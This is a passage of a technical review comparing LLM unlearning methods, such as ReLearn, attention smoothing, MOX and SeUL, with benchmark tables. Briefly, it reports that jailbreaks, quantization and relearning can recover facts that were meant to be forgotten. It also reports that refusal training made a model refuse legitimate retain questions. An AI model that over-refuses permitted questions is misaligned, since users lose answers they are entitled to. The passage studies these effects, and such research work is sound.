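Suppose the model gives "Basil" a probability of 93.6% and the target gives it 10%. A step of size 1 lowers the logit for "Basil" by 0.836, about 13 times as much as gradient ascent would, and the updates shrink to zero as the probability approaches 10%. If the model and target both give "is" 99%, its logit doesn't move. A good target therefore lowers the old answer's probability faster at first than gradient ascent does, and stops at a set level, whereas gradient ascent has no lower limit. It also protects grammar even when the loss weights every token equally.

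A written answer is a less detailed target than a full distribution. At each position it gives one token a probability of 1 and all others 0, so the model can learn to spread its probability only from a varied set of answers. A written answer also trains the model only on what follows the new answer's opening words, so the old name may still be likely after the old answer's opening words.

### Rewriting the answers

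ReLearn, a method by Xu and colleagues, uses written replacement answers. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, makes four variants of each forget question by changing the wording, adding context, adding typing errors, and changing the angle. It then writes a deliberately vague answer to each variant. Where the stored answer gives Isabella Marquez's email address, one replacement mentions only "an electronic messaging system". Any answer that fails a further check for sensitive details goes back for rewriting.

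ReLearn also splits the vague answers into openings and completions, so that the model is trained on more than question answering, and adds an equal amount of general data. It trains on all this text in the ordinary way, with a retain loss and a KL term on the retain set. No term in the loss directly lowers the probability of the stored answer.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-chat on KnowUnDo's privacy questions. A stored answer counts as forgotten if the model's reply contains under 30% of the answer's key entities or contradicts it, so a gibberish reply also counts as forgetting. GPT-4o graded the replies to the forget questions from 1 to 5 for fluency and relevance.

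| Method | Forgotten | Fluency | Relevance | Knowledge retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 4.90 | 4.74 | 98% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 1.01 | 1.00 | 6% |
| NPO with retain loss | 99% | 1.12 | 1.09 | 45% |
| NPO with KL term | 82% | 4.65 | 3.49 | 35% |
| ReLearn | 88% | 4.94 | 4.10 | 74% |

ReLearn produced the most fluent text of the unlearning methods and retained the most knowledge. But NPO with a KL term also produced fluent text, so a method that only suppresses answers does not always damage fluency. NPO's main failure here was the loss of other facts.

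On TOFU's 10% split, ReLearn forgot 81% of the answers and retained 98% of the other knowledge. Its fluency was 4.76, compared with 1.03 for GradDiff and 3.76 for NPO with a KL term. ReLearn's training was also gentler, with two passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while the other methods used five passes at rates 10 to 30 times higher. The researchers tried 10⁻⁵ for the other methods too, but chose the higher rates because they gave the best overall balance.

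ReLearn preserves grammar but changes the style. When asked how Elvin Mammadov contributed to fiction, the model replied that "the individual in question" had enriched "the realm of fiction literature". A retrained model would more likely name the author and get the details wrong. The new stock phrasing also makes replies less relevant, with the relevance score on TOFU falling from 4.32 before unlearning to 3.55 after ReLearn.

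ReLearn can also partly repair a damaged model. When Xu and colleagues applied it to a model already unlearned with NPO, the model's language and retained knowledge both improved considerably. The model still retained less knowledge than one unlearned with ReLearn alone, which suggests that NPO had damaged more than the phrasing.

Generating the data cost about $0.42 per dataset, and generation and training together took four hours on KnowUnDo. The researchers acknowledge that data generation may limit ReLearn on larger forget sets. It also exposes the private data to another model.

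### Mixing safe answers into gradient ascent

*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (October 2025) keeps gradient ascent and adds safe answers. It borrows from label smoothing, which takes some of the weight from the correct label and spreads it over all the classes. With three classes and a smoothing rate of $r = 0.3$, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

Smoothed gradient ascent treats one forget answer and $K-1$ safe answers as the classes, then reverses the signs. The forget answer and each safe answer get the coefficients

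$$-\left(1-\frac{K-1}{K}\,r\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{r}{K}.$$

A negative coefficient means ascent and a positive one means ordinary training. With three safe answers, $K$ is 4:

| Smoothing rate $r$ | Forget answer | Each safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0 (gradient ascent) | −1 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| −4 | −4 | +1 |

Only a negative rate teaches the safe answers, while a positive one suppresses them as well. (The published loss function has the opposite sign for the safe answers. The coefficients above fit the results better, because damage on the Harry Potter task shrank as $r$ became more negative.)

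The coefficients always add up to −1, so the ascent outweighs all the training on safe answers at every smoothing rate. The forget loss still has no lower bound, and it lowers the probability of every structural token in the stored answer. Like a retain loss, safe answers can counteract this only where they produce similar hidden vectors. In the main TOFU experiment, the safe examples were the retain examples most similar to each forget example, with "I don't know" as a fallback, which makes the method close to GradDiff with well-matched retain data.

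The researchers define the optimal rate as the one that gives the shortest update. Since this value changes during training, they use it only to estimate the sign of $r$, and keep $r$ fixed throughout a run. A short update is likely to do less damage, but the definition doesn't ensure that the model forgets the right thing.

The results depend heavily on the model. After unlearning passages from the first Harry Potter book, perplexity on WikiText was as follows:

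| Method | OPT-2.7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.6 | 9.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 10⁷¹ | 47.3 |
| Smoothed, $r = -0.4$ | 7 × 10³⁰ | 11.5 |
| Smoothed, $r = -2$ | 7 × 10⁵ | 18.7 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 16.2 | 9.4 |

Smoothing helped Llama-2 a great deal, but OPT remained unusable as a predictor of ordinary text. A milder setting on OPT, $r = -0.2$, gave a perfect forgetting score but a perplexity above 10⁷². On MUSE News, smoothing raised Llama-2's score for retained knowledge from 0 to 1.9, compared with 55.2 for the original model. The researchers count 1.9 as a pass because their criterion requires only a score above zero.

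On TOFU's 1% split, the best rate raised OPT's forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 but left Llama-2's at 0.007. Safe answers written by GPT-4o-mini raised Llama-2's score to 0.27 but lowered the best result for Phi-1.5 from 0.10 to 0.007. The prompt allowed GPT-4o-mini to admit ignorance or invent harmless facts. All three printed answers to the question about Al-Kuwaiti's name decline to give one.

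### Targets from the model's own predictions

A model can also supply its own target distribution, with no rewritten answers. An early version of this idea is Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. ELM compares the original model's predictions after two introductions to the same text, one attributing it to an expert and one to a novice. The target is

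$$q(v) \propto p(v)\left(\frac{p(v\mid\text{novice})}{p(v\mid\text{expert})}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. A function word that is equally likely after both introductions keeps its weight relative to other such words, while a technical term that the expert is more likely to use loses weight.

Smaller models still wrote incoherently about the erased subject, so Gandikota and colleagues added a fluency loss. They generated continuations from the target distribution and trained the new model to match that distribution at each step. This trained the model to continue generated text, which the usual losses don't do.

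The researchers measured fluency by how well a different language model could predict the replies, with lower perplexity meant to indicate better fluency. After Zephyr-7B unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, perplexity was 29.8 without the fluency loss and 11.0 with it, compared with 6.0 for the original model. However, repetitive text can also score well on this measure. A variant trained on random targets scored 9.5 while printing "crefactor" over and over. At 32 and 70 billion parameters, the fluency loss made little difference. The researchers suggest that larger models distinguish expert text from novice text more precisely.

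*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, from March 2026, gets its target by making the model worse at retrieving information. Attention gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights with softmax. The method divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$ above 1, which evens out the weights. If one of 20 tokens has a score of 5 and the rest have 0, that token's weight falls from 89% to 32% at a temperature of 2.3.

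The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with flattened attention. The student, which keeps normal attention, learns to match the teacher's full distribution at every token of the forget answers, while a retain loss or KL term preserves its behavior on other text. The loss weights all answer tokens equally, but the student stays able to predict the structural ones because the teacher still predicts them fairly well.

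The paper states separate conditions for the two kinds of token. At a position that holds a fact, the teacher must give the stored token a probability of at most $\epsilon$. At a position that holds a function word, its loss may exceed the original model's by at most $\delta$:

$$p_\tau(a_t\mid q,a_{<t}) \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log p_\tau(a_t\mid q,a_{<t}) \le -\log p(a_t\mid q,a_{<t}) + \delta.$$

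A theorem in the paper states that some range of temperatures achieves both forgetting and fluency. It assumes that recalling a fact requires attention to a few specific tokens, while function words depend on a broad mixture of tokens. The proof shows that forgetting holds above one temperature, $\tau_F$, and fluency holds below another, $\tau_G$. But the assumptions do not guarantee that $\tau_F \le \tau_G$, which is necessary for both to hold at once. The bound on forgetting is also weak, since it ensures only that the stored token is no longer the most likely one.

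The evidence for a usable temperature range is therefore mainly empirical. The researchers raised the temperature until the teacher produced gibberish, which almost always happened above 4, and then searched below that point. They chose 2.3 for all three TOFU splits. On the 5% split, utility and forgetting changed little between 2.0 and 2.8.

These results are for Llama-2-7B-chat on the 10% split, where every method also used retain data. Utility and forgetting are composite scores out of 100, and the original model's utility was 75.9. Variety is higher when replies to forget questions are less repetitive.

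| Method | Utility | Forgetting | Variety | Probability of stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 50.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| NPO | 56.6 | 73.0 | 54.4 | 12% |
| Refusal training | 5.3 | 58.8 | 98.2 | 74% |
| Refusal training with answer preservation | 74.2 | 61.3 | 97.8 | 69% |
| Attention smoothing | 73.8 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 13% |

Attention smoothing had the highest forgetting score and kept nearly all of the model's utility. Its replies about forgotten authors were more varied than NPO's, but its answers to retain questions scored 96.8 for variety, so some extra repetition remained.

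### Memorising first, then reversing

Model extrapolation, or MOX, avoids gradient ascent without choosing a replacement answer at all. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, first train the model to memorise the forget set even better, with a KL term that holds its predictions on retain text in place. They then move the original weights $\theta_0$ in the opposite direction:

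$$\theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{memorised}}).$$

So the model learns to output the stored answer, and the final model's replies are a by-product of the reversal. If memorisation were a single plain gradient step, reversing it would be exactly one gradient ascent step, with the step size multiplied by $\alpha$. The KL term would not change this, because it has no gradient while the two models are identical.

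Over many steps, the gradients during memorisation shrink, unlike those during gradient ascent. The weights therefore settle, and $\alpha$ sets a finite distance to move them back. Structural tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty contribute little to the change in weights, although the effect of repeated phrasing can still add up. A fact that the model knows almost perfectly also contributes little.

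Huang and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that gradient descent converges without collapse. The proof covers the memorising stage but not the reversal, which relies on the model behaving almost linearly near its original weights. They found that a very large $\alpha$ lowered utility, but they argue that this decline is much milder than gradient ascent's collapse and easy to detect.

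With $\alpha = 4$ on TOFU, Llama-2-7B reached a forget quality of 0.063 and a utility of 0.650, compared with 0.014 and 0.633 for gradient ascent. This was an easy test of preserving utility, since gradient ascent barely lowered it from the original model's 0.635. On MUSE News, gradient ascent reduced retained knowledge from 55.2 to 0, whereas MOX kept it at 54.9.

MOX lowered the score for knowledge of the forgotten news to 1.6, far below the retrained model's 33.1. The score measures word overlap, so nonsense would also lower it. The main results include no fluency score, so they don't show how well the model writes about the forgotten articles. MOX needs no generated data, but it requires three copies of the weights in memory and creates an intermediate model that recites the unwanted text more reliably than the original.

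### False answers and spreading refusals

A fluent replacement answer can be false. One TOFU question asks for the name of the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952, and the dataset's answer is Nikolai Abilov. After unlearning with attention smoothing, the model repeated the place and date correctly but named "the celebrated author Yevgeny Grinch". For an invented author, this is close to what a model retrained without the forgotten data would do. With real people, the same behaviour could produce a false claim about someone.

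*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* argues that replies should sound natural because gibberish reveals that unlearning has taken place and may still let someone extract the information. ReLearn requires answers to contain no new sensitive details, which reduces the risk of false claims but also makes its replies vague.

Training a model to refuse avoids invented facts, but the refusals can spread to questions it should answer. In the table above, refusal training reduced utility to 5.3 even with a retain loss. Asked for the birth date of Chukwu Akabueze, an author in the retain set, the model replied "I'm not sure." The likely cause is shared weights, which are also why gradient ascent damages templates. Hundreds of forget questions train the model to begin its answers with the same few words, and retain questions have a similar form.

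Answer preservation, a loss from earlier work, counteracts this by training the model to prefer the original answer over a refusal on retain questions. It raised utility to 74.2. Combining refusal training and answer preservation with attention smoothing gave a utility of 75.6 and a forgetting score of 86.9, both higher than with attention smoothing alone. However, refusals only suit question answering and don't help when a model has to continue a news article or a novel.

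### Removed or only covered

Refusal training is the clearest case of hiding a fact rather than removing it. The model stops giving the stored answers, but it still assigns their tokens an average probability of 74% when given the preceding tokens. Attention smoothing lowers this to 13% because it trains the model on what follows the opening of a stored answer. Someone who supplies that opening is therefore less likely to get the old name.

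ReLearn trains on different openings, so the doubt applies more strongly to it. Xu and colleagues respond with several pieces of evidence. Given the opening "Carlos Rivera's mailing address is", the original model completed the address, while the ReLearn model wrote something relevant but harmless. The predictions they read from the ReLearn model's middle and later layers included related words such as "located", but not the address.

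Storing the weights in a less precise number format lowered the forgetting rate by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO, but raised it by 1.4% for ReLearn. ReLearn had started with a lower rate, so it ended up about level with gradient ascent. A jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards, lowered the rate by 5.0% for gradient ascent and 9.1% for NPO, but raised it by 6.9% for ReLearn.

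To test ELM, Gandikota and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to recover answers about hazardous subjects from Zephyr-7B's hidden vectors. Accuracy was near chance at every layer. An automated search for a prompt that would restore the knowledge also failed after 5,000 steps. Even so, Gandikota and colleagues warn that a model may retain harmful knowledge that their tests cannot detect, and that unlearning should not be the only safeguard.

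Relearning would be a harder test for written replacement answers. Yoon and colleagues found that further training on TOFU's usual phrasing brought back most of the forgotten names. The same training could lead a ReLearn model to use its old openings again, and the names could then return because ReLearn's loss never directly suppressed them after those openings.

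## How much of the damage comes from treating tokens alike

Most of the successful remedies fix two faults of gradient ascent at once. They shift the unlearning updates away from structural tokens and also weaken those updates as training proceeds, so their success doesn't show which fix mattered more.

If the damage comes mainly from applying the loss to the wrong tokens, gradient ascent on the names alone should leave a model able to write, however long training runs. With a saturating loss on every token, the model should still lose some of its phrasing. If the damage comes mainly from the loss being unbounded, a saturating loss should protect the model even when it covers every token, but gradient ascent on the names alone should eventually wreck the model, because names and grammar depend on the same weights.

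Once every word of the 22-word answer about Al-Kuwaiti is improbable, the total push is about 22 under uniform gradient ascent and about 3 under ascent on the three-word name alone. Selecting only the name would therefore make the damage take about seven times as long, or less if AdamW enlarges the remaining steps. A saturating loss would bring the push close to zero.

### Repairing one fault at a time

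The most direct test is an ablation that Yüce and colleagues published in June 2026 alongside ATWU, their method that learns token weights during unlearning. They unlearned TOFU's 10% split from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, treating the GPT-4o labels of Zhou and colleagues as the correct choice of tokens. They combined the labels with either plain gradient ascent or the saturating loss of WGA. They also reported results for GradDiff and WGA, which use the same two losses without labels. As before, the net score is forgetting minus the loss on retained answers.

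| Forget loss | Tokens | Forgetting | Retained loss | Net score | Repetitiveness (higher is better) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | All | 37.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 563 | 55.5% |
| Gradient ascent | Labelled facts | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 | 563 | 54.5% |
| Saturating | All | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 | 568 | 56.0% |
| Saturating | Labelled facts | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 | 566 | 51.0% |

Adding labels to gradient ascent raised the net score by 15 points and making the loss saturate raised it by 17, but doing both raised it by 61. The contribution of each repair therefore depends on which is made first. Labels add 45 points when the loss already saturates, and saturation adds 47 when labels are already in use. Averaged over both orders, the two contribute almost equally, with 30 points from labels and 32 from saturation.

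Labels reduced the damage, measured as the loss of retained answers, by 5.1 points, saturation by 4.5, and both together by 9.1, so the two effects roughly add up. The large gain from combining them is almost entirely in forgetting, which rose by 10 and 12 points when the repairs were used separately and by 52 when they were used together.

One likely reason is that a less harmful forget loss can be weighted more heavily. When Yüce and colleagues tuned the two methods, GradDiff's forget loss ended up with 0.15 times the weight of its retain loss, and WGA's with about 1.5 times. Before weighting, the two forget losses have nearly the same gradient on a token that the model still predicts confidently, so WGA began with a much stronger forget gradient relative to its retain loss. GradDiff did limited damage partly because of its low forget weight, which also limited its forgetting.

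The last two columns show no loss of fluency. The original model scored 559 and 50%, and all four unlearned models scored higher on both measures. The ablation therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the trade-off between forgetting and retaining, but little about fluency. Both measures also come from general requests, and Peleg and colleagues found that a model unlearned with GradDiff can answer these almost normally while its replies about forgotten topics are gibberish.

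The shape of the loss mattered just as much when ATWU's learned weights replaced the labels. The net score was 27.2 with gradient ascent and 58.5 with the saturating loss. It reached 78.1 with the full method, which also uses the learned weight in the exponent of the loss. The learned weights reduced gradient ascent's retained loss from 13.0 to 3.8, but they also reduced forgetting from 37.8 to 31.0.

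Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, had run a milder version of this test on TOFU's 1% split. Four members of the team checked the labels for each answer by hand. The labelled words received a weight of 0.7 and all others 0.3, so the loss still covered the grammar. The saturating alternative gave each token the weight $p/(p+1)$, where $p$ is its current probability. These are the extraction strengths for Llama-2-7B, which started at about 0.85 on both sets:

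| Weights | Retained answers (higher is better) | Forget set (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | 0.408 | 0.092 |
| Saturation | 0.386 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0.428 | 0.065 |

Yang and colleagues write that saturation retained more, but in these figures it retained slightly less and forgot more. The differences are small, and the combination did not produce a gain anywhere near as large as the one in the later ablation. This is unsurprising, because the combination's weights of 0.6 and 0.4 barely distinguish facts from grammar.

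### Selection with a loss that never fades

The effect of selecting tokens is easier to isolate in SeUL, because it applies plain gradient ascent to tokens to which the original model assigned low probability. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced SeUL in *Selective Forgetting* and compared it with the uniform loss of Jang and colleagues. They removed 32 memorised passages at a time, stopped both methods at the same forgetting thresholds, and averaged five runs. The table shows perplexity on four dialogue datasets.

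| Model | Original | All tokens | Selected tokens | Share of the increase avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.6 | 539.1 | 179.8 | 73% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 26.0 | 32.4 | 28.3 | 64% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 23.3 | 30.1 | 26.7 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.0 | 21.0 | 16.3 | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.1 | 19.8 | 17.0 | 26% |

Stopping at a threshold gives the unbounded loss little time to do harm, so this test comes close to isolating the effect of treating tokens alike. In it, selecting tokens avoided between a quarter and three-quarters of the damage, with the smallest share for the two largest models. Weaker forgetting does not explain the benefit, since on Llama-2-7B the selective model correctly predicted 13.9% of the tokens in the removed passages, compared with 29.1% for the uniform model.

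These shares probably understate what good selection can do. On a sample of 50 passages, SeUL's rule marked 13.7% of the text as sensitive, while human annotators marked 3.1%, and the rule missed more than a quarter of what they marked. When Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT's labels on the smallest model, perplexity was 102.4 rather than 179.8, which avoided 88% of the increase. But these perplexities were measured on dialogues written by people, so they don't show whether a model could still write a sentence about the removed material.

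In another experiment, the researchers added the statement that Trump is the 45th president of the United States to every passage in the forget set. Given the first few words of that statement, the uniformly unlearned GPT-Neo 1.3B continued with something like a newspaper headline, while the SeUL model completed the sentence correctly. The headline was fluent, so in this example the uniform loss damaged the model's recall of a common fact but not its grammar.

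Longer training gave a very different result. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested SeUL on three collections of facts written as short sentences, such as "James Gobbo resides in Toorak". The forget loss covered only the answer at the end, here "Toorak", and SeUL had no retain loss. The paper also tested the reversed loss on whole sentences. The table below shows the results for GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The Lambada columns give perplexity on the last word of a passage, and the final column gives the logarithm of perplexity on 1,000 web texts.

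| Facts the model knew | Lambada, whole sentences | Lambada, SeUL | Web texts, SeUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 10.6 | 10.6 | 2.66 |
| 1,212 | above 10¹⁰ | 10.7 | 2.69 |
| 3,680 | above 10¹⁰ | 113.6 | 10.82 |
| 26,896 | above 10¹⁰ | above 10¹⁰ | 96.95 |

On the smallest collection, SeUL removed about 90% of the facts with almost no damage to the model, whereas the uniform loss destroyed it. SeUL did less damage even though it made three passes through the data and the uniform loss made one, at the same learning rate. This is strong evidence that the choice of tokens matters. On the second collection, SeUL removed every fact, but the model became about as bad at predicting web text as a uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which would have a loss of 10.8 nats per token. On the largest collection, the model trained with SeUL was far worse than a uniform guess.

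The broken model completed "Yago Fernando da Silva speaks and writes" with "synonymous synonymous synonymous". Its grammar collapsed even though the forget loss excluded nearly all the grammar in the training sentences, as we would expect if lowering the probability of the answers without limit also changes weights the model uses for grammar.

The test doesn't prove that the loss's lack of a limit caused the damage, because a larger collection brings more facts as well as more training steps. Removing 27,000 facts might damage a small model under any loss. The test did not include a saturating version of SeUL on the same data, which would have shown whether the missing limit was the cause. On GPT-J-6B, log perplexity stayed within 0.03 of the original on the first two collections and reached 121.94 on the third. The stability on the first two is weaker evidence of harmless unlearning than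 it seems, because the model could still answer 74% and 54% of the facts it was meant to forget.

Zhou and colleagues also found mixed results. Labels alone recovered much of the utility that Llama-2-7B lost under gradient ascent, but they barely helped Llama-3.2-3B.

### When the mask misses the facts

Choosing tokens poorly can be worse than treating them all alike. Koh and colleagues compared their entropy-based weights (ETW) with several alternatives on Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's 10% split. All the runs included a retain loss, so the uniform baseline they call gradient ascent corresponds to GradDiff. The table gives forget quality as a negative base-10 logarithm, where lower is better and anything below 1.3 passes the usual threshold.

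| Forget loss | Forget quality, negative log | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, all tokens | 2.64 | 4.3% |
| Gradient ascent, named entities only | 7.97 | 3.9% |
| Gradient ascent, nouns only | 2.75 | 3.5% |
| Gradient ascent, ETW weights | 0.49 | 3.5% |
| WGA | 2.31 | 5.4% |
| NPO | 1.03 | 6.6% |

Restricting gradient ascent to named entities gave much worse forget quality than applying it uniformly, and preserved less than half a percentage point more utility. The words that carry the facts also kept an average probability of 0.647, compared with 0.578 under the uniform loss. This is likely because many facts in TOFU, such as a parent's profession, are not named entities, while a name copied from the question is one.

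However, the ranking changed on the 5% split with the same model, where the entity mask scored 0.41 and the uniform loss 3.37. Koh and colleagues also chose each method's settings by multiplying the two columns, so the methods balanced forgetting and utility differently. This may be why the two saturating losses, WGA and NPO, lost more utility than plain gradient ascent here.

A mask removes most tokens from the loss, so it may do less damage simply because it changes the model less. ETW avoids this problem by redistributing weight within an answer while leaving the total unchanged. In these tests, the redistribution mostly improved forgetting. Forget quality was considerably better than with the uniform loss, but the saving in utility was under one percentage point, and on Llama-2-7B utility fell slightly more with ETW (1.8%) than with uniform weights (1.3%).

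Even when tokens have equal weight, the push on each one depends on its probability. If an answer has an article at 99% probability and a name at 60%, equal weights give pushes of 0.01 and 0.40 on their logits, or 0.41 in total. Moving all the weight to the name doubles its push to 0.80, while a mask that only drops the article leaves 0.40, almost the same total as before. In an answer like this one, a mask therefore reduces the total push only slightly at first. The reduction becomes large only when the probabilities of the structural tokens would have started to fall without the mask.

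### Tuning and retain terms

Tuning is a third factor. If the retain loss is strong enough and training is gentle enough, neither the uniformity of a loss nor its lack of a limit has to ruin a model's general writing. Yüce and colleagues searched over 50 settings for each method on the 1B model, then adjusted the learning rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With these settings, GradDiff, which is uniform and has no limit, had a repetitiveness score of 545 after unlearning TOFU's 10% split, compared with 546 for the original model, and a win rate of 48%.

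Tuning protected GradDiff's fluency but made it forget little. Its forgetting score was 39.7, and it lost 17.3% on retained answers. On the 5% split, its forgetting score was 24.2 and its loss on retained answers was 24.7%, which cancelled out all the forgetting. Repetitiveness still barely changed (544), even though the model lost facts about other authors.

GradDiff did forget thoroughly on RWKU, the benchmark about real public figures, which makes for a fairer comparison. There it reached almost the same forgetting score as ATWU, using Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters:

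| Method | Forgetting | Retained loss | Repetitiveness (higher is better) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 529 | 50% |
| GradDiff | 81.9 | 36.7 | 514 | 43.0% |
| WGA | 78.0 | 26.1 | 518 | 41.0% |
| ATWU | 81.4 | 22.7 | 519 | 46.0% |

At similar levels of forgetting, the saturating loss reduced damage to retained answers by 10.6 points, and ATWU's learned weights reduced it by a further 3.4. Saturation accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement, though WGA had forgotten slightly less, and the 3.4-point difference could be chance because it comes from single runs. The three methods hardly differ in general fluency. The uniform loss without a limit produced text that scored only about 3% below the original on repetitiveness, and its win rate was between those of the other two.

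A bounded loss does not guarantee fluent writing either. JensUn trains every token of the answer with a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between two distributions. On TOFU's 5% split with the 1B model, it removed everything it was meant to forget, but also 97.3% of the quality of retained answers. The repetitiveness score fell from 559 to 369, and the win rate fell to 25%. JensUn's repetitive target text is probably more to blame than saturation.

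Differences in tuning also make it risky to combine results from separate papers. For example, RMU had done worse than several preference-based methods in earlier tests on TOFU, but it outperformed all of them after the wider hyperparameter search, which included the layer it acts on. A baseline that collapses in one paper may have done so only because its learning rate was too high.

### The missing comparison

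The ablation on the 1B model is the only test here that combines accurate labels with a saturating loss, and it has only one run per combination. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, counts gibberish as forgetting. It agreed with human annotators on about 96% of 440 TOFU answers, which is enough to trust a gap of 45 points but not one of two or three.

TOFU's repeated phrasing probably exaggerates the benefit of labels, because it gives a uniform loss more chances to suppress the same words than varied prose would. Consistent with this, token weights contributed little on RWKU, whose forget set consists of ordinary paragraphs. However, ATWU had to learn those weights and may have learned them badly.

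The largest gap in the evidence is fluency on the forgotten topics. Zhai and colleagues graded replies to forget-set questions and found that models trained with uniform but saturating losses were at least as fluent as those trained with methods that select tokens. This favours saturation as the explanation, but they did not test gradient ascent on only the selected tokens, and the models had not forgotten to the same degree.

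A decisive experiment would train a model with each of the four combinations of loss and tokens until the fact-bearing words were as probable as in a retrained model. People or a classifier would then grade the replies to forget-set questions. Each combination would need several runs, with and without a retain loss. A control that masks tokens at random would also be needed, to separate the effect of which tokens are chosen from the effect of using fewer of them. Yang and colleagues tried random masks on TOFU but scored them by extraction strength, which does not distinguish a fluent wrong answer from nonsense. Training should also continue well past the point where the probabilities match, because the two explanations differ most in their predictions for gradient ascent on the names alone after the model has unlearned them.
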